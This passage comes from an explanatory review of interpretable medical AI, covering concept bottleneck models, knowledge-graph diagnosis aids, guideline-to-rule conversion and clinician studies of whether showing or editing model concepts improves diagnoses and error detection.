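NeRD needed about eight corrections for each diagnosis fixed, compared with about 34 for the bottleneck model. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers counted corrections. The bottleneck model has a separate indicator for each possible value of a finding, so changing a pigment network from "typical" to "atypical" usually means correcting two indicators.

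The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret. The researchers corrected only cases the model had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall. A clinician would also correct some cases the model had got right. Even after the researchers replaced every wrong statement, 53 of the 73 diagnoses stayed wrong. The findings mentioned may not have been enough to identify the disease, or the model may have relied more on the image than on its own text. Testing deliberately false corrections would help to separate these explanations, but Yang and colleagues report no such test.

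Three dermatology-trained experts for Derm7pt and two for a second image set read explanations without the images and rated how likely the lesion was to be melanoma or malignant. They earned up to 2 points for a confident right answer and lost up to 2 for a confident wrong one. NeRD's explanations scored 1.17 on Derm7pt and 0.94 on the second set, compared with 0.67 and 0.81 for text that listed every finding. Removing one or two findings at random from NeRD's text lowered its scores to 0.83 and 0.31, so the selected findings seem to matter. But each expert saw only eight cases, all from the training data. The computer had built those explanations from the true labels and the known diagnosis, so the study tested the method for producing the training text, not what the trained model writes about a new patient.

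### DiagLink's knowledge graph

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGLINK*, describe a system that connects its suggestions to a medical knowledge graph with about 130,000 entries. A language model, GPT-4.1, first interviews the patient by chat and drafts possible diagnoses. The system then looks up the patient's symptoms in the graph and scores nearby diseases:

score(disease) = 1/distance to symptom 1 + 1/distance to symptom 2 + …

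Distance is the number of links on the shortest path. A disease one link from two of the symptoms and two links from a third scores 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5. The language model compares the best-scoring diseases with its own suggestions and ranks the top three.

The physician sees the patient's history, the graph around each diagnosis, and written reasoning with treatment advice, which she can edit. She can check whether a disease causes a symptom and see who last reviewed that part of the graph. The score counts links regardless of their meaning, and the language model makes the final ranking, so a correct path in the graph doesn't prove that it determined the disease's rank.

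Experts can also correct the graph. The language model drafts a description of a disease, an expert edits it, and the system turns the approved text into new links. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether such edits improve later diagnoses. They say that testing this would require long-term use.

Their study had 12 physicians and 12 people playing patients from scripted cases. Each case went to three physicians, one for each version of the system. In Baseline A, the physician interviewed the patient herself by text and had the same graph and language model as separate tools. Baseline B was the full system, but it hid its diagnoses until the physician had committed to hers.

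| Version | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis in top three | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 18.6 minutes |
| Baseline B | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 9.8 minutes |
| DiagLink | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 7.8 minutes |

The time saved is large, but most of it also appeared in Baseline B, so that part didn't depend on seeing the diagnoses early. Automating the patient interview probably accounts for much of it. The differences in accuracy amount to two or three cases. The experts could also accept a closely related diagnosis as correct.

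Zhou and colleagues compared DiagLink with Baseline B to look for anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first suggestion one sees. They found no significant difference and concluded that DiagLink has no noticeable anchoring effect. The study was too small to support that conclusion. With 12 cases, a difference would have been significant only if one version had beaten the other by at least six cases.

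There was one case, however, where the physician using DiagLink left the correct diagnosis out of the top three. The patient had lung scarring caused by the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, and had told the system about taking an antibiotic every night but couldn't remember its name. The system suggested three other causes of lung scarring, and the physician submitted the same three, even though the physicians reported trusting the system's correct diagnoses much more than its incorrect ones. Zhou and colleagues consider this case acceptably safe because the system also recommended a detailed scan and finding out the drug's name, which could have led to the right diagnosis.

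### Turning guidelines into rules that run

With formal rules, the expert no longer has to wonder whether the written steps produced the conclusion, because a program derives it from them. The rules in this case come from a published guideline, unlike those that models learn from patient data. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate British guidelines on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them, then the rules. One rule, in simplified form, is:

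consider an urgent CT scan if age ≥ 60 and weight loss and at least one of (diarrhoea, back pain, abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, constipation, new diabetes)

Three clinicians independently reviewed each rule after a short introduction to the notation. They saw the guideline's sentence, the formal rule and a plain-English version side by side, and classified the translation as correct, incorrect, incomplete, invented or missing. Their agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.72 for both guidelines.

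The pancreatic guideline produced 40 rules and the lung guideline 56. Translation accuracy for lung cancer averaged only 54.8%. The six worked examples in the prompt all came from the pancreatic guideline, and the lung guideline's wording was more varied. A simpler method that wrote the rules in one step scored 58.2% on lung cancer, but chance could explain the difference.

Most faulty rules left something out, such as the word "urgent". The review form described incomplete rules as still clinically effective, which seems generous when the missing word affects how soon a patient gets a scan. The model also made errors with sequence. It did not represent bile duct drainage as a separate procedure when the instruction was to offer a scan before the drainage. The model rarely invented content, and did so once in the pancreatic rules, where it changed "CT" to "pancreatic protocol CT". Clinicians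 can catch all these errors by comparing a rule with the sentence it came from.

Reading rules one at a time is less likely to reveal what happens when they are applied to a patient. Gupta and colleagues ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions, from which the language model had extracted the facts. The system produced 59 of the 77 recommendations that should have applied, plus seven that shouldn't have. The researchers attribute most of the errors to missing or superfluous patient facts, not to the rules. The paper's patient-by-patient results show that seven of the 18 misses involved the same recommendation, which never appeared for any of the seven patients it should have applied to. Test cases expose this kind of repeated failure quickly, but these 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules.

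Missing information causes another problem, because the program treats anything not recorded as false. One rule offers a particular CT scan to people with pancreatic abnormalities and no jaundice. If nobody has recorded whether a patient with these abnormalities has jaundice, the program treats her as not having it and offers the scan. A clinician won't catch this by comparing the rule with the guideline, because the two match.

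Other projects rely more on automatic checks. *MedGuideX* (2026) turns each recommendation into a decision tree and then into a short computer program, and checks that the program runs and agrees with the tree. The program can pass these checks and still be wrong if the tree misstates the guideline.

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), two AI coding assistants wrote the code that runs guideline rules. The paper's authors reviewed the code against the guidelines, which they say isn't independent clinical validation. A language model in their system decides whether a condition such as "locally advanced disease" holds for the patient, and it writes the final answer after the rules have run. Only the rules in between are formal, so an expert also needs to check what goes into them and what the model does with their output.

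### Statutes and company policies

Lawyers face the same task when governments turn tax and benefit laws into software. Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, lets a lawyer and a programmer do this together, without a language model. They work through the statute article by article, keeping each passage of law in the same file, next to the code that implements it. Statutes often give a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Catala code can follow the same order, so the lawyer can compare each piece with its article without understanding the whole program.

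This arrangement helps with omissions and misreadings, and the conversation can also reveal that the law is ambiguous. When Catala's developers encoded French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. Conflicts between distant articles are harder to find by reading. If two exceptions apply to the same family and the law doesn't say which takes priority, someone may notice the problem only when they run the program on such a family.

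Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use formal rules to test what a chatbot tells people. The owner of a policy, such as a human resources manager, uploads the policy document, and a language model extracts variables and logical rules from it. The manager reviews and edits these, then tries out sample questions. When the chatbot later answers an employee, a language model translates the exchange into the same variables, and a logic program checks whether the answer agrees with the rules.

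Suppose the policy grants parental leave after more than 12 months of service. The manager can read the extracted rule to see whether "more than 12" has become "at least 12", but she can't see how the system will translate a message from an employee who "started around this time last year". If the system records 13 months, the logic program can approve a wrong answer even though it applies the rule correctly. The check tests whether the chatbot's answer fits the policy, which is often what the manager needs to know, but it doesn't examine the chatbot's reasoning.

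## Do clinicians diagnose better when they can see and correct the concepts?

Patients benefit from a readable model only if their doctors make better decisions with it. Seeing the model's concepts might be enough to improve a doctor's diagnoses, or she might also need to change some of them and look at the new result. An experiment can separate these two possibilities by comparing four conditions: no AI, the model's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with its concepts, and the diagnosis with concepts the user can edit. The three main studies of clinicians each cover only some of these conditions.

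### Showing clinicians the melanoma features

Chanda and colleagues tested the first three conditions between July and December 2022. The 116 clinicians who finished included 82 board-certified dermatologists and 33 residents. Each diagnosed 14 lesions (seven melanomas and seven harmless moles), with one lesion shown twice to test consistency.

In the first phase, the clinicians diagnosed the lesions without AI and explained each diagnosis by picking features from the list. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions with the system's diagnosis beside each image. At least two weeks after that, they diagnosed them again, and the system also listed the features it had detected, outlined them on the image, and rated the evidence for them as strong or weak. The clinicians could not change the features.

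| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement came with the diagnosis alone. That comparison covers 109 clinicians, because seven others joined only at the second phase. Adding the features raised accuracy for 52 clinicians, lowered it for 34 and made no difference for 30. The p-value for this step was 0.34, which means that if the features had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about a third of the time.

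The system was right on about 81% of the test images. Given this and the agreement figures, clinicians must have accepted roughly 80% of its correct diagnoses without the features and 82% with them, which may explain why the gain was so small. They also accepted more of its wrong diagnoses with the features, which cancelled part of the benefit, although that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.126). A clinician who accepted every answer would have scored about 81%, well above the 73.2% that the group achieved with the features.

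The features had a much clearer effect on how clinicians felt. As well as the 17.5% rise in trust, there was a 12% rise in their confidence in their own diagnoses, compared with the phase that showed only the diagnosis. Trust depended heavily on whether the system agreed with them, averaging 7.6 out of 10 when it did and 4.8 when it didn't. The system's warnings that its evidence was weak made no difference to trust, which averaged 6.96 with those warnings and 6.95 when the system reported strong evidence.

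When the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, trust also tended to be a little higher the more the system's features overlapped with those the clinician had picked in the first phase (a correlation of 0.23). When both diagnosed a harmless mole, the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because so many clinicians rejected the "melanoma simulator" explanation.

Extra confidence is useful to a doctor who is right, but it may make a doctor who is wrong less likely to ask for a second opinion. The rise in confidence is therefore hard to count as a benefit without a clear gain in accuracy.

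### A second study finds a gain

Much of the same team improved the system and repeated the last comparison in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions, eight of them melanomas, first with only the system's diagnosis and then with its explanation too. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). It went up for 34 dermatologists, down for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

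On 16 images, a gain of 2.8 percentage points is about 0.45 more correct diagnoses per dermatologist. Most of the dermatologists took part online, where accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. Another 25 did the task on site with a dedicated eye tracker, and their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%. That gain is similar, but the group was so small that it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

The researchers suggest three reasons why this study found a significant gain and the earlier one didn't. The dermatologists only had to diagnose, without rating their confidence and trust each time. The system was also more accurate (86.5% on its main test set), and it showed only its most confident explanation instead of everything it had detected. All three reasons are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

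The two results may not conflict, because a true gain of one or two points would be consistent with both. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −1 to +3 points in the earlier study and from about 0.6 to 5 points in the later one.

The eye tracker recorded fixations, the brief pauses of the gaze on one spot. Dermatologists made more fixations per image when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed, both when they saw only its diagnosis (19.6 versus 14.2) and when they also saw explanations (22.7 versus 16.7). The researchers acknowledge that fixations can't show why someone looked at a particular spot, so the extra ones don't prove that dermatologists were checking the features.

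### The problem with a fixed order

In both studies, everyone saw the explanations in the final phase, so better scores in that phase could come from the explanations or from practice.

The eye-tracking researchers acknowledge that the first reading may have influenced the second. Their main defence is earlier research, mostly in radiology, showing that physicians are poor at recognizing medical images they have already seen. They also left at least two weeks between phases and didn't tell participants that the lesions were the same.

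These precautions make it less likely that dermatologists remembered particular lesions, but they don't rule out a practice effect. By the second phase, each dermatologist had worked through 16 cases with the system and might have learned when to believe it. An improvement of half an image would account for the entire gain. Participants may also have been more diligent in one phase than the other, a limitation noted in the paper.

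The usual solution is to have half the participants start with explanations, so that practice helps both conditions equally. Neither study did this. Practice could also account for some of the 6-point gain from the bare diagnosis in Chanda and colleagues' study, though its effect would have to be much larger to explain the whole gain. The first phase of that study could also have hidden some of the value of the explanations, because the clinicians had already gone through the feature list for every lesion.

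Both studies also gave no patient history and used only biopsied lesions, half of them melanomas, whereas most lesions in an ordinary clinic are clearly harmless. The features always came with outlines on the image, so neither study shows how much the named concepts contributed on their own.

### Letting clinicians change the concepts

Furby and colleagues gave clinicians a real concept bottleneck model to correct. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs, five of melanomas and five of seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless, wart-like growths). Each of the model's 22 SkinCon concepts had a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the model updated its diagnosis whenever a clinician moved a slider. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

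Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes on 32 of the 120 readings. Two of the seven made nearly 60 of the changes. The researchers classed 48 changes as corrections, in which a clinician moved a slider once, to or near one end. They classed the other 45 as exploration, such as moving a slider back and forth to see how the diagnosis changed.

The seven clinicians who used the sliders got 55 of 70 diagnoses right (78.6%), and the five who didn't got 39 of 50 right (78.0%; one-sided p = 0.46). With so few clinicians, the result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 12, so it shows very little about whether the sliders help. The clinicians also chose whether to use the sliders, so the two groups may have differed in skill or patience.

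The clinicians' changes generally brought the concepts closer to SkinCon's labels but mostly didn't make the model's diagnosis more accurate, and accuracy tended to fall as the number of changes grew. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model relied on different concepts from the ones clinicians considered important. Leakage or an incomplete concept set could also explain these results, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

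### Did correcting the model improve trust?

The model was right on seven of the ten photographs. Clinicians agreed with its first diagnosis on 65.6% of the readings where they moved a slider (21 of 32) and on 81.8% of the rest (72 of 88). The researchers take this as a sign that clinicians' trust was better founded when they moved a slider, because 65.6% is close to the model's accuracy of 70%, while 81.8% is well above it.

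But clinicians could agree with the model as often as it is right and still accept its wrong diagnoses. If seven of its ten diagnoses were right, a clinician could accept seven that included all three wrong ones. The sliders also may not have caused the lower agreement, since people are more likely to investigate a diagnosis they already doubt.

The paper also reports that agreement rose by almost 13 points after clinicians changed the concepts, but that includes matches with any diagnosis the model gave along the way. For the model's final diagnosis alone, agreement was 65.6%, the same as at the start.

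The clinicians were more accurate (78.3% overall) than the model, but the study did not test them without AI or with only the model's diagnosis, so it is unknown how they would have done without the model. They also lacked the patient history and extra photographs they would normally have. On a questionnaire about the quality of the explanations, they gave a mean score of 0.68 out of 1, which the researchers describe as average for that questionnaire.

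### Corrections at the blackjack table

To get a larger sample, Furby and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack. The model used a picture of the cards to predict concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and suggested a move. Each person played one game without the model and 14 with it.

The researchers divided the players into eight groups of 13. Four groups had a model that chose the best move 99% of the time. The other four had a model that did so 81% of the time, because it had learned some of its cards from a different deck. The table shows how often players made the best move according to a strategy guide. It leaves out the groups that also saw heat maps.

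| What players saw | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, but the player changed none | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, and the player changed at least one | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players who saw the concepts did better than those who saw only the move (p = 0.042). This was a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that concepts can only help. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.08.

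Changing the concepts had no clear benefit overall. Across all the groups that could edit concepts, players who did so were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't (p = 0.195). The 8.6-point advantage with the less accurate model is weak evidence that editing helps, because it comes from comparing players within one group of 13 who chose for themselves whether to edit. With the accurate model, the difference went the other way. Corrections could plausibly be more useful when the model makes more mistakes.

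### Separating seeing from changing

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, recruited lay people online and randomly assigned them to all four conditions. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants, 705 remained. In one study, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, of which the model had classified eight correctly.

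The researchers kept the task simple by using a model with only six concepts and checking that all six were visible in every bird photograph. The table compares the results with the clinicians' results.

| Study | No AI | Answer only | Concepts shown | Concepts editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | – |
| Eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists | – | 79.9% | 82.7% | – |
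| Furby and colleagues, 12 clinicians | – | – | – | 78.3% |
| Bogani and colleagues, emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Bogani and colleagues, sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

The rows aren't comparable because the tasks differed. In the two rows from Bogani and colleagues, showing the concepts with the answer added 2 or 3 points over showing the answer alone, but neither difference was significant. The gain was about the same size as in the eye-tracking study. Making the concepts editable added at most one more point.

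One reason may be that people left most of the model's mistakes alone. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email study, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. The oracle corrections used in experiments fix every wrong concept and change none of the right ones. About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did, which is close to the five of 12 clinicians who made no edits in Furby and colleagues' study.

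In the sparrow study, people were right 88% of the time on photographs where they changed a concept and 79% where they didn't. When the researchers left out everyone who had never changed a concept, accuracy among those who could edit the concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people shown only the answer (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues conclude that people have to use the controls to get the full benefit.

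That comparison is weaker than the randomized one because it removes the least engaged people from only one condition. The researchers acknowledge this but think it can't explain the whole difference, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email study. However, effort may matter more with unfamiliar birds than with emails, so the email result doesn't rule that explanation out.

Using the controls may also have lowered people's opinion of the model. In both studies, people who had changed concepts were less inclined to say the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the answer, though overall trust scores did not differ significantly. A little less trust could be reasonable, since the model was wrong on two items out of ten.

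### How rarely researchers test this on clinicians

Such experiments are rare. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that use rules, graphs and other symbols to explain or constrain neural networks, and found few experiments with people. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* found that only 17 of 387 core studies evaluated their explanations rather than just presenting them.

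In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) screened 5,687 records for studies in which clinicians had assessed the explanations, and kept 51. They rejected 90 articles after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. The review concludes that in several studies, concept-based explanations were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and more objective measures. But it calls the evidence methodologically fragile and rates any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias. Furby and colleagues' study had 12 clinicians, so it would count as a moderate risk at best.

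Recent work on new models mostly does not test corrections by clinicians. Yang and colleagues call one of their experiments "Clinician Intervention", but the corrections came from stored labels. Ma and Gilhuijs leave tests with radiologists to future work.

In *RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026), six radiology residents judged a model's findings on 200 chest X-rays, covering 19 concepts such as fractures and pacemakers. They considered its yes-or-no answers correct 83% of the time on average, but only 55% for fractures. This is a useful check of the concepts and shows which findings a radiologist should trust least, but it doesn't show whether the residents would have read the X-rays better with the model's help.

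### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose each clinician reads the same cases twice, once with the model's diagnosis alone and once with the concepts as well, and half the clinicians start with the concepts. The number of clinicians needed is roughly:

n = 7.84 × (s ÷ d)²

Here d is the gain the trial should be able to detect, and s is the standard deviation of clinicians' individual changes in accuracy. The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size d at the usual 5% significance level.

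The eye-tracking study reported an effect size of 0.29, which is the average gain divided by s. So s is about 2.8 ÷ 0.29 = 9.7 points. To detect a gain of three points, the trial would need:

n = 7.84 × (9.7 ÷ 3)² ≈ 82 clinicians

Each would read 16 cases twice. For a 90% chance of success, the number rises to about 110. The eye-tracking study had 76, so it was close to the right size, although it included no formal calculation of this kind.

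If each clinician worked under only one condition, nobody would need to read the same case twice. But the trial would then need about 230 clinicians in each group, judging by how much clinicians varied in the same study. Giving each clinician more cases would reduce that number, but participants in the eye-tracking team's pilot study tired after about 20 images.

The eye-tracking study also used only 48 lesions, which adds uncertainty because explanations may help with some lesions and mislead with others. The formula doesn't account for this variation. Neither melanoma paper reports how much the effect varies between lesions, but if the standard deviation were 20 points, the average effect across 48 lesions would have a standard error of 20 ÷ √48 = 2.9 points, about as large as the gain.

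To detect a three-point gain, the trial needs a total standard error of about 1.1 points. With fewer than about 350 lesions, variation between lesions alone would push the standard error above that, however many clinicians took part. A more realistic design would have about 200 clinicians, each reading 16 lesions from a pool of 600.

A trial of corrections would be harder still, because clinicians don't correct every case. In Furby and colleagues' study, clinicians moved a slider on 27% of readings. If that rate held, corrections would have to improve accuracy on those cases by about 11 points to raise overall accuracy by three points. A three-point improvement on those cases would raise overall accuracy by only 0.8 points. Detecting that gain would take more than 1,100 clinicians, even if we ignore variation between lesions.

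## Do explanations help clinicians catch the model's errors?

An explanation can help most when the model is wrong, because it may reveal the mistake to a clinician who would otherwise have accepted the answer. Average accuracy doesn't show whether this happens. If a model is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more closely will tend to raise the average, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. The first melanoma study found signs of this problem, but they could have been due to chance. Other experiments have tested more kinds of explanation, and some planted wrong answers.

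### Written explanations for lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. GPT-4V explained whatever diagnosis the classifier had made, so its text did not show how the classifier had reached it. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

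In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, with the AI's help.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
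| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most damage when it was wrong. Written explanations came out ahead overall only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong:

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 ≈ 7.7

If the effects stayed the same, the gain would disappear with an AI that was right about 61% of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. She says that a wrong model hurts people more than a right one helps them, and that the average rose because the team had trained a very good model. Most of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points, so the help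 did little to improve melanoma detection.

One of the misleading explanations was for an unusual-looking but harmless mole that the classifier had called a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other, a textbook sign of melanoma that was at least arguably visible. Xu and colleagues report that the written explanations rarely described signs that were absent but often relied on ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay reader can check that a mole is a bit lopsided but may not know how lopsided a harmless mole can be.

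In the second experiment, which was harder, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, which could show any of 34 conditions. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protects physicians from bad advice.

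That may be true, but these physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Each saw two or three photographs that the AI had got wrong. At 11.5% accuracy, a physician working alone would have got about 0.3 of those right on average, so always following the AI could hardly have lowered the score. A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more, is better evidence that experience helps.

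The study's measure of deference can also misclassify people who ignore the AI. It counts participants as deferential if they were wrong about every photograph the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each of two such photographs would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting both wrong and being counted as deferential. The researchers also found that deferential participants had been less accurate without AI, but the definition would produce some of that difference by itself.

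Accounts of the study differ on whether written explanations helped or harmed physicians. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, accuracy rose with every kind of explanation, but it rose least with written ones, by 8.1 points less than with the prediction alone. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). Written explanations did have one clear benefit. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

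### Explanations that exposed a biased model

An older experiment gave clinicians explanations that should have revealed the model's fault. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked clinicians to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to the trade magazine OR Manager (2023). Half saw only the AI's predictions, and the other half also saw an explanation based on the image. Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had made systematically biased.

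Clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the ordinary model and its explanations than without AI, but 11.3 points lower with a biased model. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not offset this drop. The flaw was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

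To use that clue, a clinician would have had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out that the model was responding to signs of old age, and then discount the prediction. A named concept might have made the first two steps easier, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't include named concepts. For example, a doctor could probably reject the claim "Predicts this diagnosis because the patient is over 80" at once, much like the asthma rule.

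### What 51 studies found about trust and safety

In their systematic review of medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues counted how many studies involved clinicians and recorded whether explanations helped or hurt. The table covers only studies that measured the outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
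| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second row overstates the effect of explanations because some studies compared AI with explanations to no AI. In one of the review's positive examples, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone, and 88.5% with the prediction and heat maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding heat maps was not significant, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing the heat maps were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect.

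The first row is harder to interpret, because higher trust is only useful if people come to trust the right answers. Suppose an explanation makes a clinician follow the AI more often, but equally so for right and wrong advice. Then:

change in accuracy = extra reliance × (AI's accuracy − clinician's own accuracy)

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a trainee 70%, following the AI in an extra 10% of cases raises the trainee's accuracy by one point. For a specialist who is right 90% of the time, the same increase in trust lowers accuracy by one point. A trust questionnaire would show the same encouraging increase for both.

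Only six studies tested safety directly, for example by including cases the AI had got wrong. In one, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had picked because it was wrong. In another, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. A third, with only six clinicians, is especially relevant to concept-based models because its explanations gave scores for named attributes, along with typical examples. These explanations raised clinicians' confidence in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

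The two studies with good results both aimed to make clinicians think harder. One gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both studies were small, and Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

The review also describes a larger experiment that it left out of its main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical attributes. An eye-tracking study, also outside the main analysis, offers a possible reason. Physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, so they may not have read explanations that could have exposed the problem.

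### Approving of the reasoning and accepting the advice

When a language model uses tools, the reader can see what it looked up or calculated as well as its argument. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, tested whether this affects trust. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases with images, mostly from exams and textbooks. They compared the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 with and without tools, and preferred the version with tools in 265 cases (84%). The most common reason was that it cited guidelines or research.

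In one case, a patient with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard treatment. With tools, it searched the guidelines, found that adenosine could cause a severe asthma attack, and switched to verapamil, the right answer. A physician could check each of these steps.

But the model with tools gave the right answer in only 34.9% of cases, or about 110 of the 315. Even if the physicians preferred its reasoning in all of those, at least 155 of the 265 explanations they preferred led to a wrong answer. Their preference for an explanation over the alternative was evidently not a good sign that its reasoning was correct.

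Yan and colleagues also report that physicians over-relied on 23.9% of this model's wrong answers, but that figure doesn't measure what clinicians would do with a patient. The physicians ranked three models' answers from first to third and could not give a diagnosis of their own. A wrong answer counted as over-reliance if it came first, even if all three were wrong. A correct answer counted as unfairly distrusted if it came second to another correct answer.

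Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject advice in 21 short fictional cases each. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were wrong. In each case, participants made their decision and rated their trust before learning whether the recommendation was right. They gained points for good decisions and lost points for bad ones.

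On average, participants rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point trust scale, after allowing for other differences. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). The first wrong recommendation came after four correct ones. Average trust in it was about 3.5 out of 7, yet 28 of the 68 participants accepted it.

The participants were still somewhat useful as a check. They made the right decision 66% of the time, while accepting all the advice would have been right 48% of the time. But a drop in average trust was a poor guide to whether they would reject the advice. The cases were unusual, since few hospitals would keep using a system that was wrong more than half the time. The researchers also recruited the participants through a paid online panel and did not verify that they were licensed clinicians.

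Trust in one recommendation also tended to carry over to the next. For each extra point of trust in the previous recommendation, people rated their trust in the current one 0.27 points higher. A wrong answer might therefore make clinicians warier of the next answer, even if that one is right. The carry-over could also arise because some people give high ratings to everything.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

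The most common proposal is to have clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's answer, so that the answer can't shape it. Xu and colleagues compared this order with showing the AI's answer first. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Columbia DBMI reports that the researchers hadn't expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians. However, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy, and the measure of deference has the weakness described above.

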